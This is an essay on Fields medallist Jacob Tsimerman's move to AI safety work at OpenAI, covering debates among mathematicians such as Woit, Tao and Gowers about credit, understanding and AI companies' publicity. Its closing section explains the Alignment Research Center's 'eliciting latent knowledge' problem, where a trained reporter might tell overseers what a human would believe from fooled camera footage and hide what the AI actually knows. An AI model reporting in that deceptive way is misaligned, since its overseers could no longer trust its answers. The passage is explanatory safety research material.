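Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, has spent most of his career working on how to precisely define a theory of particles whose left-handed and right-handed forms are subject to different forces. He is better known for his blog, Not Even Wrong, and a book of the same name, in which he argues that string theorists have oversold their subject. He is just as suspicious of publicity from AI companies.

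Discussing Hartnett's remark about a requiem, Woit wrote that he was trying not to spend too much time thinking about AI and mathematics, but that Tsimerman's story was hard to ignore. He offered no opinion on Tsimerman's forecast because he had never been interested in that kind of problem-solving and had no idea whether people could still compete with AI agents at it in a few years. But he thought Tsimerman's situation made him "a very special case". If hardly anyone else shares Tsimerman's reasons for leaving research, his departure is poor evidence about the future of mathematics.

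### Nothing left to win, and better pay

Woit took his first reason from Quanta Magazine's account of how Tsimerman gave up contests after his perfect IMO score. Woit thought the Fields Medal puts a professional mathematician in much the same position, because it is the most prestigious of the many awards in mathematics.

The comparison is only partly right. A medallist can still prove a better theorem than the ones they won for, while a contestant with a perfect score can't improve on it. But winning did remove the goal that had guided Tsimerman's choice of projects for two years.

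Woit's second reason was money. He wrote that a medallist gets university offers with very good pay and the freedom to work on anything, but that OpenAI pays a great deal more. He gave no figures in July, but in early November he gave two in *OpenAI Conference at KITP* (2026), a post about a physics workshop organised by one OpenAI employee and five visiting scientists at the company. He cited an average of $1.45 million a year for one grade of OpenAI research scientist. He had also heard, from a source he considered reliable, of at least one package worth $2 million a year for a research mathematician or physicist. Woit said he normally objects when people explain scientists' choices by their pay, but he thought the sums were now too large to ignore.

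Neither figure is Tsimerman's salary, and even if we knew his salary, we wouldn't know why he took the job. His history is slight evidence against money as the motive. As a graduate student, with no medal or permanent post, he tried working at a trading firm and went back to research because he liked it more. Money could still have influenced where he chose to work on AI safety, since a university or charity would probably have paid him less than OpenAI.

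### What earlier medallists did after winning

Woit had no data on whether winning the medal changes people, but the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran had already studied the question. *Prizes and Productivity* (2013) compared 47 Fields medallists with 43 near-rivals before and after the year of the award.

Borjas and Doran needed the rivals for comparison because a medallist's output might fall for ordinary reasons. People tend to win prizes at a high point, and everyone gets older. They started with mathematicians who had won at least one of six other major prizes but never the Fields Medal, then kept the half with the most-cited early work. Luck is part of the reason such mathematicians go without the medal. Congresses are four years apart, so a mathematician's birthday can determine eligibility. Oded Schramm, who never won, missed the age limit for the 2002 medal by about three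 weeks.

For each rival, the economists treated the last congress at which he or she could have won as the "medal year". They could then estimate the effect of winning as a difference between two changes:

effect of the medal = (medallists after − medallists before) − (rivals after − rivals before)

Their statistical model also controlled for each person's usual output, the calendar year and age. They took publication records from 1939 to 2011 from the American Mathematical Society, which sorts papers into 73 fields.

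| | Medallists | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year, ages 20–39 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Papers a year, ages 40–59 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Chance that a paper is in an unfamiliar field, before the medal year | about 5% | about 5% |
| The same chance, after the medal year | about 25% | about 10% |

In the model, medallists published about 1.4 fewer papers a year than they would have without the medal, a drop of roughly 24%. Their papers also became less likely to be among the most cited, and they took on slightly fewer students. Borjas and Doran (2015) reported the same pattern in the version they published in the Journal of Human Resources. In the raw figures above, though, the gap comes more from the rivals speeding up than from the medallists slowing down.

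Borjas and Doran defined each person's familiar fields as the two in which that person had published most before the medal year, plus the 15 fields closest to each. They estimated that the medal raised the chance of publishing in an unfamiliar field by about 15 percentage points. For someone writing four papers a year, that means 0.6 extra papers a year in unfamiliar fields. Each took about 0.2 years longer to prepare, so the medallist lost about 0.12 years of working time annually, or 12%, which is half of the 24% drop. They suggested that the rest might be leisure, because economic theory predicts that people work less when they become richer and more secure.

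Their best-known examples are people who made the change successfully. Stephen Smale won the medal for work on the shapes of many-dimensional spaces, then surprised a young physicist by saying he was studying oscillators, such as pendulums and springs. That work became part of the mathematical foundation of chaos theory. David Mumford turned to the mathematics of vision.

The study has several limitations. The standard error on the 1.4 papers is about 0.7, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Some of the rivals qualified by winning the Abel or Wolf Prize, which tend to come late in a career, so the method partly selects people who stayed productive. Borjas and Doran repeated the comparison without winners of those prizes and got similar results, which answers much of that objection. The split between new fields and leisure is a rough calculation, and they didn't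 measure leisure. They counted only papers in mathematics and related subjects, so a medallist who joined a company and published little would look much like one who had stopped working.

The study supports Woit's suspicion that winners behave differently afterwards, but it gives less support to his explanation. Borjas and Doran stressed the freedom winners gain to try something that interests them or might fail. Winners could also still compete for the Abel Prize, which is worth nearly $1 million. Five of its first 13 winners already had a Fields Medal.

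Like the medallists in the study, Tsimerman could choose projects after winning without thinking of the prize committee. Those medallists rarely left their own areas before they won, but he had begun turning to AI safety by 2025.

### Credit, and the comparison with chess

Woit's third argument applies to anyone who likes to compete, with or without a medal. Mathematicians who compete with each other, he wrote, follow strong norms about crediting ideas to the people who had them, but AI agents don't. A model may produce a proof using an idea it learned from somebody's paper without citing the source, so the person who had the idea loses both the race and the credit.

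He compared this with chess, which people went on playing against each other after programs could beat any human player. Woit didn't explain why, but the rules must be a large part of it. Tournament players aren't allowed to consult a program during a game, and organisers can check for cheating. Stronger programs also don't spoil the game for spectators, who come to see which of two people will win.

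Mathematics has no such rules. People work on a problem for months in private, and a proof is just as correct if a model found the main step. Woit therefore thought mathematics might come to resemble chess in which everyone uses a program, some openly and some in secret. He wrote that "winning" would still be possible but would mean something very different. It might mostly show who had access to the best program.

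Woit originally wrote that Tsimerman specialised in "competitive" problem-solving. A reader pointed out that Tsimerman's post on X was about the problems that come up in research, not contest problems. Woit deleted the adjective and explained that he had only meant to place Tsimerman at the problem-solving end of a spectrum, with theory-building at the other end.

Woit still thought competition was an important factor. His impression was that many problem solvers have been competitive since their first contests. He wrote that someone who wants credit for solving problems has an obvious reason to mind a new tool, unlike someone who only wants them solved. Woit admitted that he didn't know Tsimerman and was relying on Hartnett's description of him as a man who loves to be first. Another commenter added that young people looking for a job need credit whether they are competitive or not.

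Woit could have made a stronger case from Tsimerman's words. Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that contests teach you to stay with one problem for hours while almost certainly stuck, and added, "If that's not research math, I don't know what is." He doesn't separate contests from research as sharply as Woit's reader did. He also described his method in competitive terms. He learns the tools of one area and takes them to another where they would be useful but nobody has used them yet. He called this "the golden goose".

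AI threatens that advantage. Mathematicians at the congress most often told Understanding AI's reporter that they used AI to learn techniques from unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, said that he used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help, and that AI now directs him to the right results. Tsimerman can still spot a good connection before others do, but his advantage is smaller once anyone can find the tools.

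### Credit after July

The question of credit became much more pressing in September, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on it for a year with some help from AI agents. According to OpenAI's write-up, the company began work on 1 September after a rumour that it later realised was related to Alpöge.

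OpenAI said, in a reply quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differed significantly. It thought anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. Two people working alone can usually say whether they talked to each other, but OpenAI could not be certain what had influenced its model. Woit had worried about something close to this in July.

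Woit responded in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) by suggesting that mathematicians adopt a standard from experimental science. They could still use AI agents but would have to explain in detail how they got their results, including the prompts, the dates and the training data. Others could then learn the methods, and it would be easier to settle who got a result first. Journals could also treat a result that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that needed human insight.

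One commenter replied that nobody asks human mathematicians to explain where their inspiration came from. Woit answered that he wanted enough information for mathematicians to understand these tools and decide how to deal with them, not reproducibility. Peter Shor, known for a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers, pointed out that disputes over priority are older than AI. He knew of someone who had mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher elsewhere. That researcher soon posted a similar result, and the first person could do little about it. So the norms that Woit praised in July sometimes fail among people too, though Shor expected the companies' much larger stakes to make things worse.

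In October OpenAI released 722 papers at once, after running its model on about 4,000 open problems. Woit argued in *Slopocalypse* (2026) that the company was exploiting a weakness in how mathematicians reward each other. They give credit for solving problems, although a solution is only a proxy for new understanding, and he said OpenAI was grabbing as many of "the chips on the table" as it could. In *Getting Access* (2026) he reported a similar fear among physicists. Some discussions at the OpenAI-linked workshop were open only to academics, because many participants thought people connected to AI companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models.

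### Woit's own taste in mathematics

Woit acknowledged how different he is from Tsimerman. Contests never appealed to Woit, partly because he has never cared much about winning. He also couldn't see why anyone would spend time on intricate problems that need only elementary methods when there was so much deeper mathematics to learn, some of it with unexpected connections to fundamental physics. He wrote that he hadn't yet seen AI agents do anything new and important that he would care about, "but maybe that's just a matter of time".

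Woit was a poor judge of that in July, as he more or less admitted. In the comments he said that he hadn't used the better AI tools and knew of their abilities only second-hand. He said he didn't want to pay the companies, was lazy, and thought it would become clear which tools were useful if he waited.

By the autumn, physicists were using AI in Woit's own speciality. In October Nathaniel Craig, who was visiting OpenAI for a year, used its model GPT-6 Astra to extend a 1998 approach to the problem of left- and right-handed particles. Woit called the collaboration very interesting in *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026), but judged the result a modest advance on a programme that others had abandoned for good reason. He thought real progress needed a deeper idea, far beyond what current models could contribute. A few weeks later, in *New Morning* (2026), he welcomed a paper on the same subject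 by the Fields medallist Edward Witten, who credited Claude Opus 5.5 with technical help. Woit found it encouraging to see AI help "a great talent do even better". He had become more willing to see AI as a good assistant, but still didn't expect it to supply the ideas he cares about most.

### How special is he?

The commenter who went furthest in treating Tsimerman as an exception claimed to know him a bit and warned against using him as a barometer for mathematics. The commenter described him as extremely energetic, someone who likes to try different things and do them well. He has a black belt in judo, plays the piano, performs improvised theatre, co-wrote a play and cooks at an almost professional level. The commenter thought Tsimerman might simply need something new, and might be bored with AI safety in two years.

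This is one anonymous person's impression, though Tsimerman's love of improvised theatre is public knowledge. The impression fits well with a temporary leave, but less well with his decision to also become scientific director of a new safety institute.

Woit's own position became less clear in the discussion. When John Baez, a mathematical physicist, commented that mathematics is about understanding deep patterns, Woit replied that Tsimerman probably wouldn't say that this drives him, and that many mathematicians, like him, enjoy difficult puzzles and make a career of them. Woit saw some evidence that AI would disrupt their kind of mathematics first. So in Woit's view, Tsimerman is special because of his medal and the offers it brings, but many mathematicians work the way he does. The medal may explain why he could leave so easily, but it gives the others no reason to think that AI won't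 disrupt their work.

Woit's post also doesn't mention AI safety. Having nothing left to win is a reason to stop competing, and a high salary is a reason to join an AI company, but neither is a reason to work on preventing human extinction. Tsimerman had given his reasons for doing that work before he won, and he accepted both the medal and the chance to use its publicity for the cause. His stated reasons explain his choice of work better than Woit's explanation does, though Woit's is more useful for explaining why he was free to make the move in July.

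The other three winners are a partial check on this. AI companies would presumably have been glad to hire them too, but none announced a move to one. Other mathematicians had already joined AI companies without winning a Fields Medal. Tsimerman differed from the other winners in how soon he expected AI to overtake mathematicians and in how dangerous he thought it was.

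## The view that mathematics is about understanding

In the comments under Woit's post, John Baez rejected the idea of a requiem. He wrote that most people who think AI will kill mathematics don't seem to know much about what mathematics is. In his view, it is about "understanding the deep patterns in reality", not solving puzzles that somebody sets or competing, though people can turn it into a competition. If AI gets better than people at understanding those patterns, he wrote, "so be it", because mathematics will have moved on rather than died.

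Woit doubted that this describes Tsimerman's motives. He also thought it very unclear whether AI would ever help with the deep patterns that he and Baez both care about. Another commenter pointed out that universities make mathematics a competition whether or not anyone likes it, since graduate students and postdocs compete for a few permanent jobs by publishing results.

Baez and Woit can both be right, because Baez was talking about mathematics and Woit about mathematicians. Mathematics could survive even if everyone who came for the puzzles left. But Baez is unusual in not minding whether humans or AI do the understanding. Most mathematicians who share his view that mathematics is about understanding mean human understanding, so they have more to lose from AI than he does.

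### Tao's lecture

Terence Tao gave the most detailed version of the view in his congress lecture on 24 July, which he wrote up the following month in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He left open how capable AI would become. He asked people to suppose that it would soon handle a reasonable fraction of research tasks at a reasonable cost, and then to work out what they wanted from research.

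Tao compared the present with the crisis in the foundations of mathematics, which lasted from about 1900 to 1930. Mathematicians had long proved theorems about sets and infinities without saying exactly what these were. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that the informal rules contradicted themselves. Under those rules there is a set of all sets that don't contain themselves, and it contains itself exactly when it doesn't. The crisis led mathematicians to adopt explicit axioms, which have survived a century of testing. Tao expects something similar to happen now to mathematicians' values, which are mostly unwritten.

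The comparison is encouraging, but mathematicians found the paradoxes themselves and could resolve them at their own pace. This time much of the pressure comes from companies. Tao argued that mathematicians should decide where to use AI. "We set the rules on what's acceptable or not," he said, as quoted in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

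Mathematicians have many goals, including solving problems, building theories, training students and making beautiful things. In the past, progress on one usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem tended to invent a technique that other people then learned, taught and found uses for, so counting solved problems was a fair way to measure progress on the other goals. Tao thinks AI will break this link. He cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

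He took problem-solving as his example and asked what mathematicians really want when they want a problem solved. He found each answer incomplete and ended with five stages.

| Stage | What goes wrong if mathematicians stop there | What Tao expects of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find a proof | Many of the proofs are wrong | Already speeds this up |
| Check it | Nobody understands the correct proof | Already speeds this up, with languages such as Lean |
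| Explain it | The text reads smoothly but teaches little | Mixed results so far, likely to improve |
| Have other mathematicians digest and accept it | Published results pile up unconnected | Can filter papers but not replace referees |
| Work it into the textbooks | | Helps least here |

The third row reflects Tao's argument that an explanation can be too polished. When people write up a proof, he argued, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma usually shows which parts they found hard, so readers learn where to slow down. He showed a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he had covered in frustrated notes when he was young. Tao learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually he sought them out.

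Tao called the last stage the most valuable and the hardest to automate, because it needs slow, broad agreement among mathematicians, which neither an author nor a machine can produce alone. His reason is true almost by definition, since only mathematicians can decide what mathematicians accept. But it is a weaker guide to how much work people will have, because an AI system might still write the textbook that mathematicians agree on.

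He also wants more credit for the later stages. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, he remarked that nobody gets a medal for refereeing papers.

Tao's main fear, Scientific American reported, was that mathematicians are "very, very close" to seeing AI prove a major result that "no human can understand and explain". He suggested that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By that standard, a proof that no person can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has checked every line.

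Tao predicted a kind of indigestion, with proofs arriving faster than people could check them, write them up or fit them together. OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October was an early test, and his prediction held up well, at least for the first few weeks. The papers addressed 372 open problems, and mathematicians were still trying to digest them in November, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The number theorist Frank Calegari welcomed the release as a watershed, but in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026) he also called the papers "atrociously written" and said that some were wrong.

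### Vakil's happy story

Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, was more optimistic. The night after Tao's lecture, he told Scientific American that a result is important only if mathematicians find meaning in it. He thinks mathematics will remain a human activity as long as that is true, no matter who or what finds the proofs.

Vakil's example was the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable had found days earlier. Several leading mathematicians had gathered on a popular blog to work out why the conjecture was false, and they found the answer fascinating. Vakil thought the model had made their job more fun rather than doing it for them. "It's only a happy story," he said, adding that somebody in the room was probably explaining the counterexample to somebody else at that moment.

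The example suits his argument unusually well because the counterexample was so easy to check that mathematicians could start on the interesting part at once. Tao was worried about proofs that run to several hundred pages and whose main idea is hard to find, which would give mathematicians much less pleasure.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT accepted that an expert human is still very useful for making sense of AI's results. But he told the magazine it wasn't clear how long that would last, how to train people to be that kind of expert, or "whether they will even want to be".

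### The Leiden Declaration, and why Gowers didn't sign it

Mathematicians had started writing down their values before the congress. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, the Netherlands. A smaller group spent the next eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which they published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it.

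The drafters list five values. Proofs should give certainty and show why something is true. Results should have specific authors, who take credit and responsibility for them. Anyone should in principle be able to follow an argument without secret knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. And besides results, mathematics should produce "understanding, clarity, and judgment" in the people who do it.

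They make 23 recommendations to mathematicians, their organisations and policymakers. They ask individual mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, to find and credit the sources behind a result, to keep authorship human, and to consider whether preserving these values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". They want organisations to insist on peer review and to support research laboratories independent of industry, and they want governments to regulate AI companies. They ask companies that work with mathematicians to meet the same standards as colleagues and to let employees speak openly about company policy.

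Much of this is about credit and control more than understanding. A company that disclosed everything and cited everyone could still publish proofs that nobody enjoys reading.

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, attended the Leiden workshop but didn't sign the declaration. On 26 July, he wrote in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that he was very glad it existed but was less certain than its drafters on several points, including human authorship. No person has claimed credit for solving the unit distance problem, and he thought nobody should, although people had explained the proof beautifully and the model had drawn on human work.

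He then imagined a future in which AI has solved many problems, computers have verified the solutions, and a language model will explain any of them in as much detail as a reader wants. He asked whether mathematicians should resist this. It would take much of the fun out of the subject, he wrote, and he would be sad to lose a way of life that had sustained him for forty years. But he found it hard to argue that everyone should do mathematics the slow way because a tiny fraction of humanity enjoys it. He suggested that theorems without names attached might bother people no more than stars that aren't named after astronomers.

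Gowers does want to resist the loss of mathematical culture. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the books and papers would survive, but nobody would know how to use them, and reviving the subject would take decades. He fears AI could have much the same effect by leaving people with no reason to spend years becoming experts.

To prevent this, he would change who gets the credit. If one person gets an AI model to solve an important problem in a single attempt, and another works out what the solution means and teaches it to everyone else, he thinks the second should get most of the credit. That credit would be closer to the gratitude people feel towards the writer of a beautiful textbook than to admiration for speed or talent. Tao had reached nearly the same conclusion from his five stages.

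### The Fields medallists' statement

On 8 September OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Three days later Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medallists had signed. They wrote that AI could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but that AI companies' push to solve these problems as benchmarks was harming mathematics.

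The signatories mainly argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. Famous problems used to mark progress because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which other people would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them. The signatories fear that an accelerating supply of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". They accept that AI could also deepen the study of mathematics, and say the outcome depends on the people who control AI.

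Tao's tone had hardened since July. A few months earlier, he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. In the week of the statement, he wrote on his blog that the situation had deteriorated markedly (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

Yu Deng is the only one of the four 2026 medallists among the 25 original signatories, so Tsimerman's absence is weak evidence of disagreement by itself. More than 7,000 other people added their names within a week, but on 17 September Gowers still described Tsimerman as a non-signatory.

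Gowers, who hadn't signed either, agreed in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that mathematics was in crisis but objected to the letter's central claim. He has argued for 25 years that mathematicians lie on a spectrum between those who solve problems in order to understand and those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He was reluctant to tell the second group, which includes him, that their temperament was "wrong". He called Tsimerman's May post a beautiful account of an attitude very similar to his own. Gowers has had early access to OpenAI's models, though the company has never paid him.

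He did agree with the signatories that people learn a great deal from working on a problem, even one they can't solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125  
7, 19, 37, 61  
12, 18, 24  
6, 6

He found that repeatedly taking the differences between consecutive *n*th powers always ends in a constant row, which for cubes is 6, or 3 × 2 × 1. It didn't help with Fermat, but he understood the topic much better when a teacher covered it years later because he had discovered it himself.

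The story makes it harder to hope that people can stop solving problems and still understand mathematics, because Gowers gained his understanding by trying to solve a problem. If students stop struggling with problems because a machine can answer them, they may also understand less of its answers.

Others thought the medallists were blaming the companies for something mathematicians had done first. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU in Munich, agreed that understanding matters most but pointed out that universities and journals had rewarded output for decades. The computational biologist Lior Pachter wrote in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026) that if understanding were really the goal, mathematicians would have taken better care of their students and ideas. He also noted that the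 signatories, who criticised the companies for rushing, said they had lacked time to consult more widely.

These are good criticisms of the profession, but they don't show that the medallists are wrong about what mathematics is for. Tao had already said in July that what mathematicians reward differs from what they say they value.

### If machines also explain

The harder objection is that AI may take over the explaining too. Doğan asked why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay poor at the rest. In July Gowers had raised the same objection to his own proposal that mathematicians write books about AI's discoveries, suggesting that a future version of ChatGPT might chat with a reader about their tastes and then write the ideal textbook for them. Tsimerman said in his lecture at the congress that AI would soon propose conjectures and insightful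 definitions as well as proofs, according to Plus.

One response is to give academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as universities now do for new proofs. The mathematician Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos, proposed this and argued in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that it would also help outsiders see what mathematicians contribute. Such credit would correct the incentives Doğan complained about, but it wouldn't reserve the work for humans if a model could write such explanations too.

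Calegari doubts that mathematicians will run out of questions to work on. OpenAI's October papers barely touched the central questions of the Langlands programme, a large set of conjectures connecting number theory with other areas. Even answering all of those questions, he wrote, would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks mathematics is a finite list of problems, but Tsimerman has a different worry, because he expects AI to be better at the next questions too.

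Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, told the medallists that their objections would not age well. He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but said that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and called understanding "in some sense, a luxury". In his view, they can build on verified machine proofs and choose which ones to study closely. That is a reasonable account of how people use mathematics, but it is less comforting to Gowers, who fears that eventually nobody will have a reason to study any of the proofs closely.

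The strongest reply doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. Michael Harris, who helped draft the Leiden Declaration, told Scientific American that "math is about human flourishing". People do it out of passion, whether or not it is useful to anyone else. Understanding a theorem is still worthwhile when an AI system can explain it perfectly, just as it is when a good teacher can. This gives people a reason to do mathematics, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it.

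This view also won't satisfy people who enjoy finding a proof much more than reading one. In *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, the theoretical computer scientists Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026) suggested that such people might reconsider why they value their work. They wrote that if its worth has become inseparable from producing results and showing individual ability, the fault may lie in that idea of the work. That may be good advice, but following it would require problem solvers to change what they love. Tsimerman ended his lecture by telling the audience that some version of today's mathematics would be lost, and that "it's ok to grieve that".

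## The charge that he abandoned mathematics for a company

Some mathematicians at the congress were angry with Tsimerman. Scientific American's reporter wrote that many in the community saw his move to OpenAI as a betrayal. Several people said he was naive to try to change the company from within. Some called it a mistake to give a Fields Medal to someone about to leave research.

A mathematician could hold any of these views without the others. Someone who thinks the medal was wasted would presumably object just as much if he had left mathematics for a job unrelated to AI. Someone who is glad he works on safety may still doubt that OpenAI will listen to him.

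### Who the critics are

Almost none of the harshest critics let reporters use their names. The professor who told Coda Story that it was a "dick move" spoke off the record, and Scientific American attributed the complaints only to "several mathematicians" and "some". The critics may have had good reasons, since most of the doctoral students whom the magazine's reporter approached about AI wouldn't give their names either, fearing that any opinion on it could hurt their careers.

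These remarks are good evidence that some people were angry, but not of how many. Because the critics are anonymous, nobody can ask them what exactly they think Tsimerman betrayed, or whether they had wanted the medal themselves. Kai Williams of Understanding AI, who conducted interviews at the same congress, reported much disagreement about the future of the profession but no complaints about the job at OpenAI. Scientific American's "many" may be right, but it is one reporter's impression.

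The named critics were milder than the anonymous ones. Spektrum reported harsh criticism, but Luca Ambrogioni's Lionel Messi joke was about wasted talent, and Geordie Williamson was sad rather than angry. Michael Harris came closest to the anonymous charges. He resented Tsimerman's public warnings and called mathematicians naive if they hoped AI companies would ever willingly follow the field's standards of research conduct. Those standards cover matters such as credit and citation, so his remark isn't evidence of whether a company would act on a warning about a dangerous model.

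Tsimerman wasn't hurt when Scientific American's reporter passed on the complaints. "I want to break what I view as a taboo," he said, meaning the idea that people shouldn't talk about things that are true but scary. That answers the accusation that he frightened students, but the magazine printed no reply from him to the charge of betrayal. Neither he nor OpenAI responded to Coda Story's request for comment.

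### Was the medal wasted?

Scientific American described the medal as meant to free young prodigies to spend their lives advancing mathematics. The official criteria, achievement and promise, are looser. John Charles Fields, the Toronto mathematician who founded the prize, wanted it to encourage winners to achieve more and to spur on others, but winners make no formal commitment to continue.

The complaint would also fit several earlier medallists who left research or changed employers. Cédric Villani, who won in 2010, entered the French parliament in 2017 and wrote a report on AI policy for the government. He returned to academic work after losing his seat in 2022. Michael Freedman, who won in 1986, joined Microsoft in 1997 and spent many years there trying to build a quantum computer using ideas from topology. Alexander Grothendieck, who won in 1966, resigned from his institute in 1970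 because it accepted some military money. He then campaigned against war and environmental damage.

Villani left seven years after winning his medal, Freedman eleven and Grothendieck four, while Tsimerman announced his move within hours of winning his. These precedents support a medallist's right to leave but don't answer the complaint about timing.

The committee awarded all four available medals, so passing over Tsimerman would have let it honour someone else, perhaps someone in their last eligible year. But it would then have had to judge candidates partly on how likely they were to stay, which is hard to predict and has little to do with the quality of their theorems. Borjas and Doran's study also suggests that the medal is an unreliable way to encourage mathematicians to prove more theorems.

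### Betrayal, and mathematics as advertising

The word "betrayal" makes more sense if mathematicians and AI companies are on opposite sides, and by August some mathematicians thought they were. Max Weinreich of the City University of New York published a case for refusing to use AI in mathematics at all. Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at Caltech, argued that mathematicians have "moral obligations to avoid collaborating with AI companies". By that standard Tsimerman did something wrong, but so did everyone else who took such a job, including Ken Ono, a leading number theorist who gave up a tenured chair at the University of Virginia in December 2025 to join the start-up Axiom Math. Huxiu's Chinese report *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* ("Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman announces he is joining OpenAI's safety department", 2026) mentioned Ono as part of a wider movement.

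Much of the anger was about publicity. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist and mathematician at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Coda Story that he understood the companies' pitch to be that they have solved mathematics, the hardest intellectual activity there is, and can therefore solve everything. One start-up uses almost those words as its slogan. Naomi Sweeting, a new assistant professor at MIT, told Scientific American that companies were using her field "as fodder for press releases" and that their agendas had nothing to do with mathematicians' goals. The mathematician Srikanth Iyengar said the companies "only care about money."

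Ila Varma teaches in Toronto, where Tsimerman also taught. She told Coda Story that AI companies were using mathematics, against many mathematicians' wishes, to tell society that their product is intelligent and that people should let it think for them.

In AFP's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Harris connected the publicity to fundraising, describing "a competition to the death" in which the main laboratories use mathematics to attract investors. The article was published in June, as several AI companies prepared to sell shares to the public. The Leiden Declaration, as quoted by The Next Web, also warns policymakers that the industry has a strong commercial incentive "to overstate the capabilities of their products".

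Grochow still accepted that the models now produce real, new mathematics. "You can't say it's all BS," he said. The pitch is weak where it extrapolates from mathematics to everything else. A computer can check a proof line by line, but it can't check a legal strategy that way, so success at proofs is a poor guide to how well a model will do at legal strategy.

Tsimerman had helped with this publicity before he joined the company, whether or not he meant to. He was one of nine mathematicians who checked OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, according to Huxiu. He admitted that he had tried the same approach and given up because it would take too long. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) quotes him as saying that he would have accepted the result in any journal "without hesitation". His praise was sincere and the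 proof was correct, but the praise was also valuable to OpenAI.

Tsimerman's name is also useful to OpenAI, because having a Fields medallist on the safety team may reassure customers and regulators even if his research fails. But he has also used the attention to encourage people to work on AI safety and to support a way of pausing AI development, which is an unusual message for an AI company to promote. OpenAI probably benefits from the appointment, but that doesn't mean his work there is for show.

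### The welcome, and a meeting at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff were pleased to have him. Boaz Barak welcomed him within hours, and Huxiu's report the next morning mentioned a post by Mark Chen, a senior executive. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, was already working with him. In early August the two helped run a day-long meeting for about 40 mathematicians at OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The meeting was about what research and education should look like once AI surpasses people at mathematics.

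The Washington Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, reported that the meeting had been in preparation for months. Tsimerman had therefore probably been in regular contact with the company before the medal ceremony, but this doesn't show that he had already accepted a job there.

The guests included people who had publicly criticised how AI companies treat mathematics. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, one of the Leiden Declaration's organisers, attended and told the newspaper that a proof nobody understands doesn't become part of the literature. Daniel Litt gave his gloomy talk there. Bubeck replied that the talk described a future "we" don't necessarily want, and listed other futures the guests had discussed. Hundreds of people might work on one problem, as in software engineering. Mathematicians might use AI models as physicists use particle accelerators, or choose among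 AI's discoveries like museum curators. The field might instead turn to AI safety.

"We have to put the people, the human, the mathematicians first," Bubeck said. The statement was generous, but it didn't commit OpenAI to anything. Tsimerman was more modest about the meeting, saying that mathematicians had no consensus about what they wanted and that the point was to have a dialogue.

### What a mathematician could do about safety

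Whether Tsimerman was naive depends partly on whether there is useful work for him to do. One problem that needs mathematicians is "eliciting latent knowledge", the subject of one of 15 projects listed in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a programme run by ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, explained the problem in 2021 with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security camera will show after any action it might take. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal numbers might then represent the theft correctly, while the video it predicts still shows a diamond. The owner wants to ask whether the diamond is really there and get an honest answer.

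An obvious approach is to train a second program, called a reporter, that reads the internal numbers and answers questions about them. People supply the right answers in situations they can check, and training adjusts the reporter until it agrees with them. Unfortunately, at least two very different reporters would pass:

- honest(*z*) = whether the diamond is there, according to the internal numbers *z*
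- imitator(*z*) = whether a person watching the video would think it is there

In every training example the person is right, so honest(*z*) = imitator(*z*). The two differ only when the video would fool the person, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answer to train on. More examples of the same kind won't help, just as you can't tell from a set of dots alone which of the many curves through them continues correctly.

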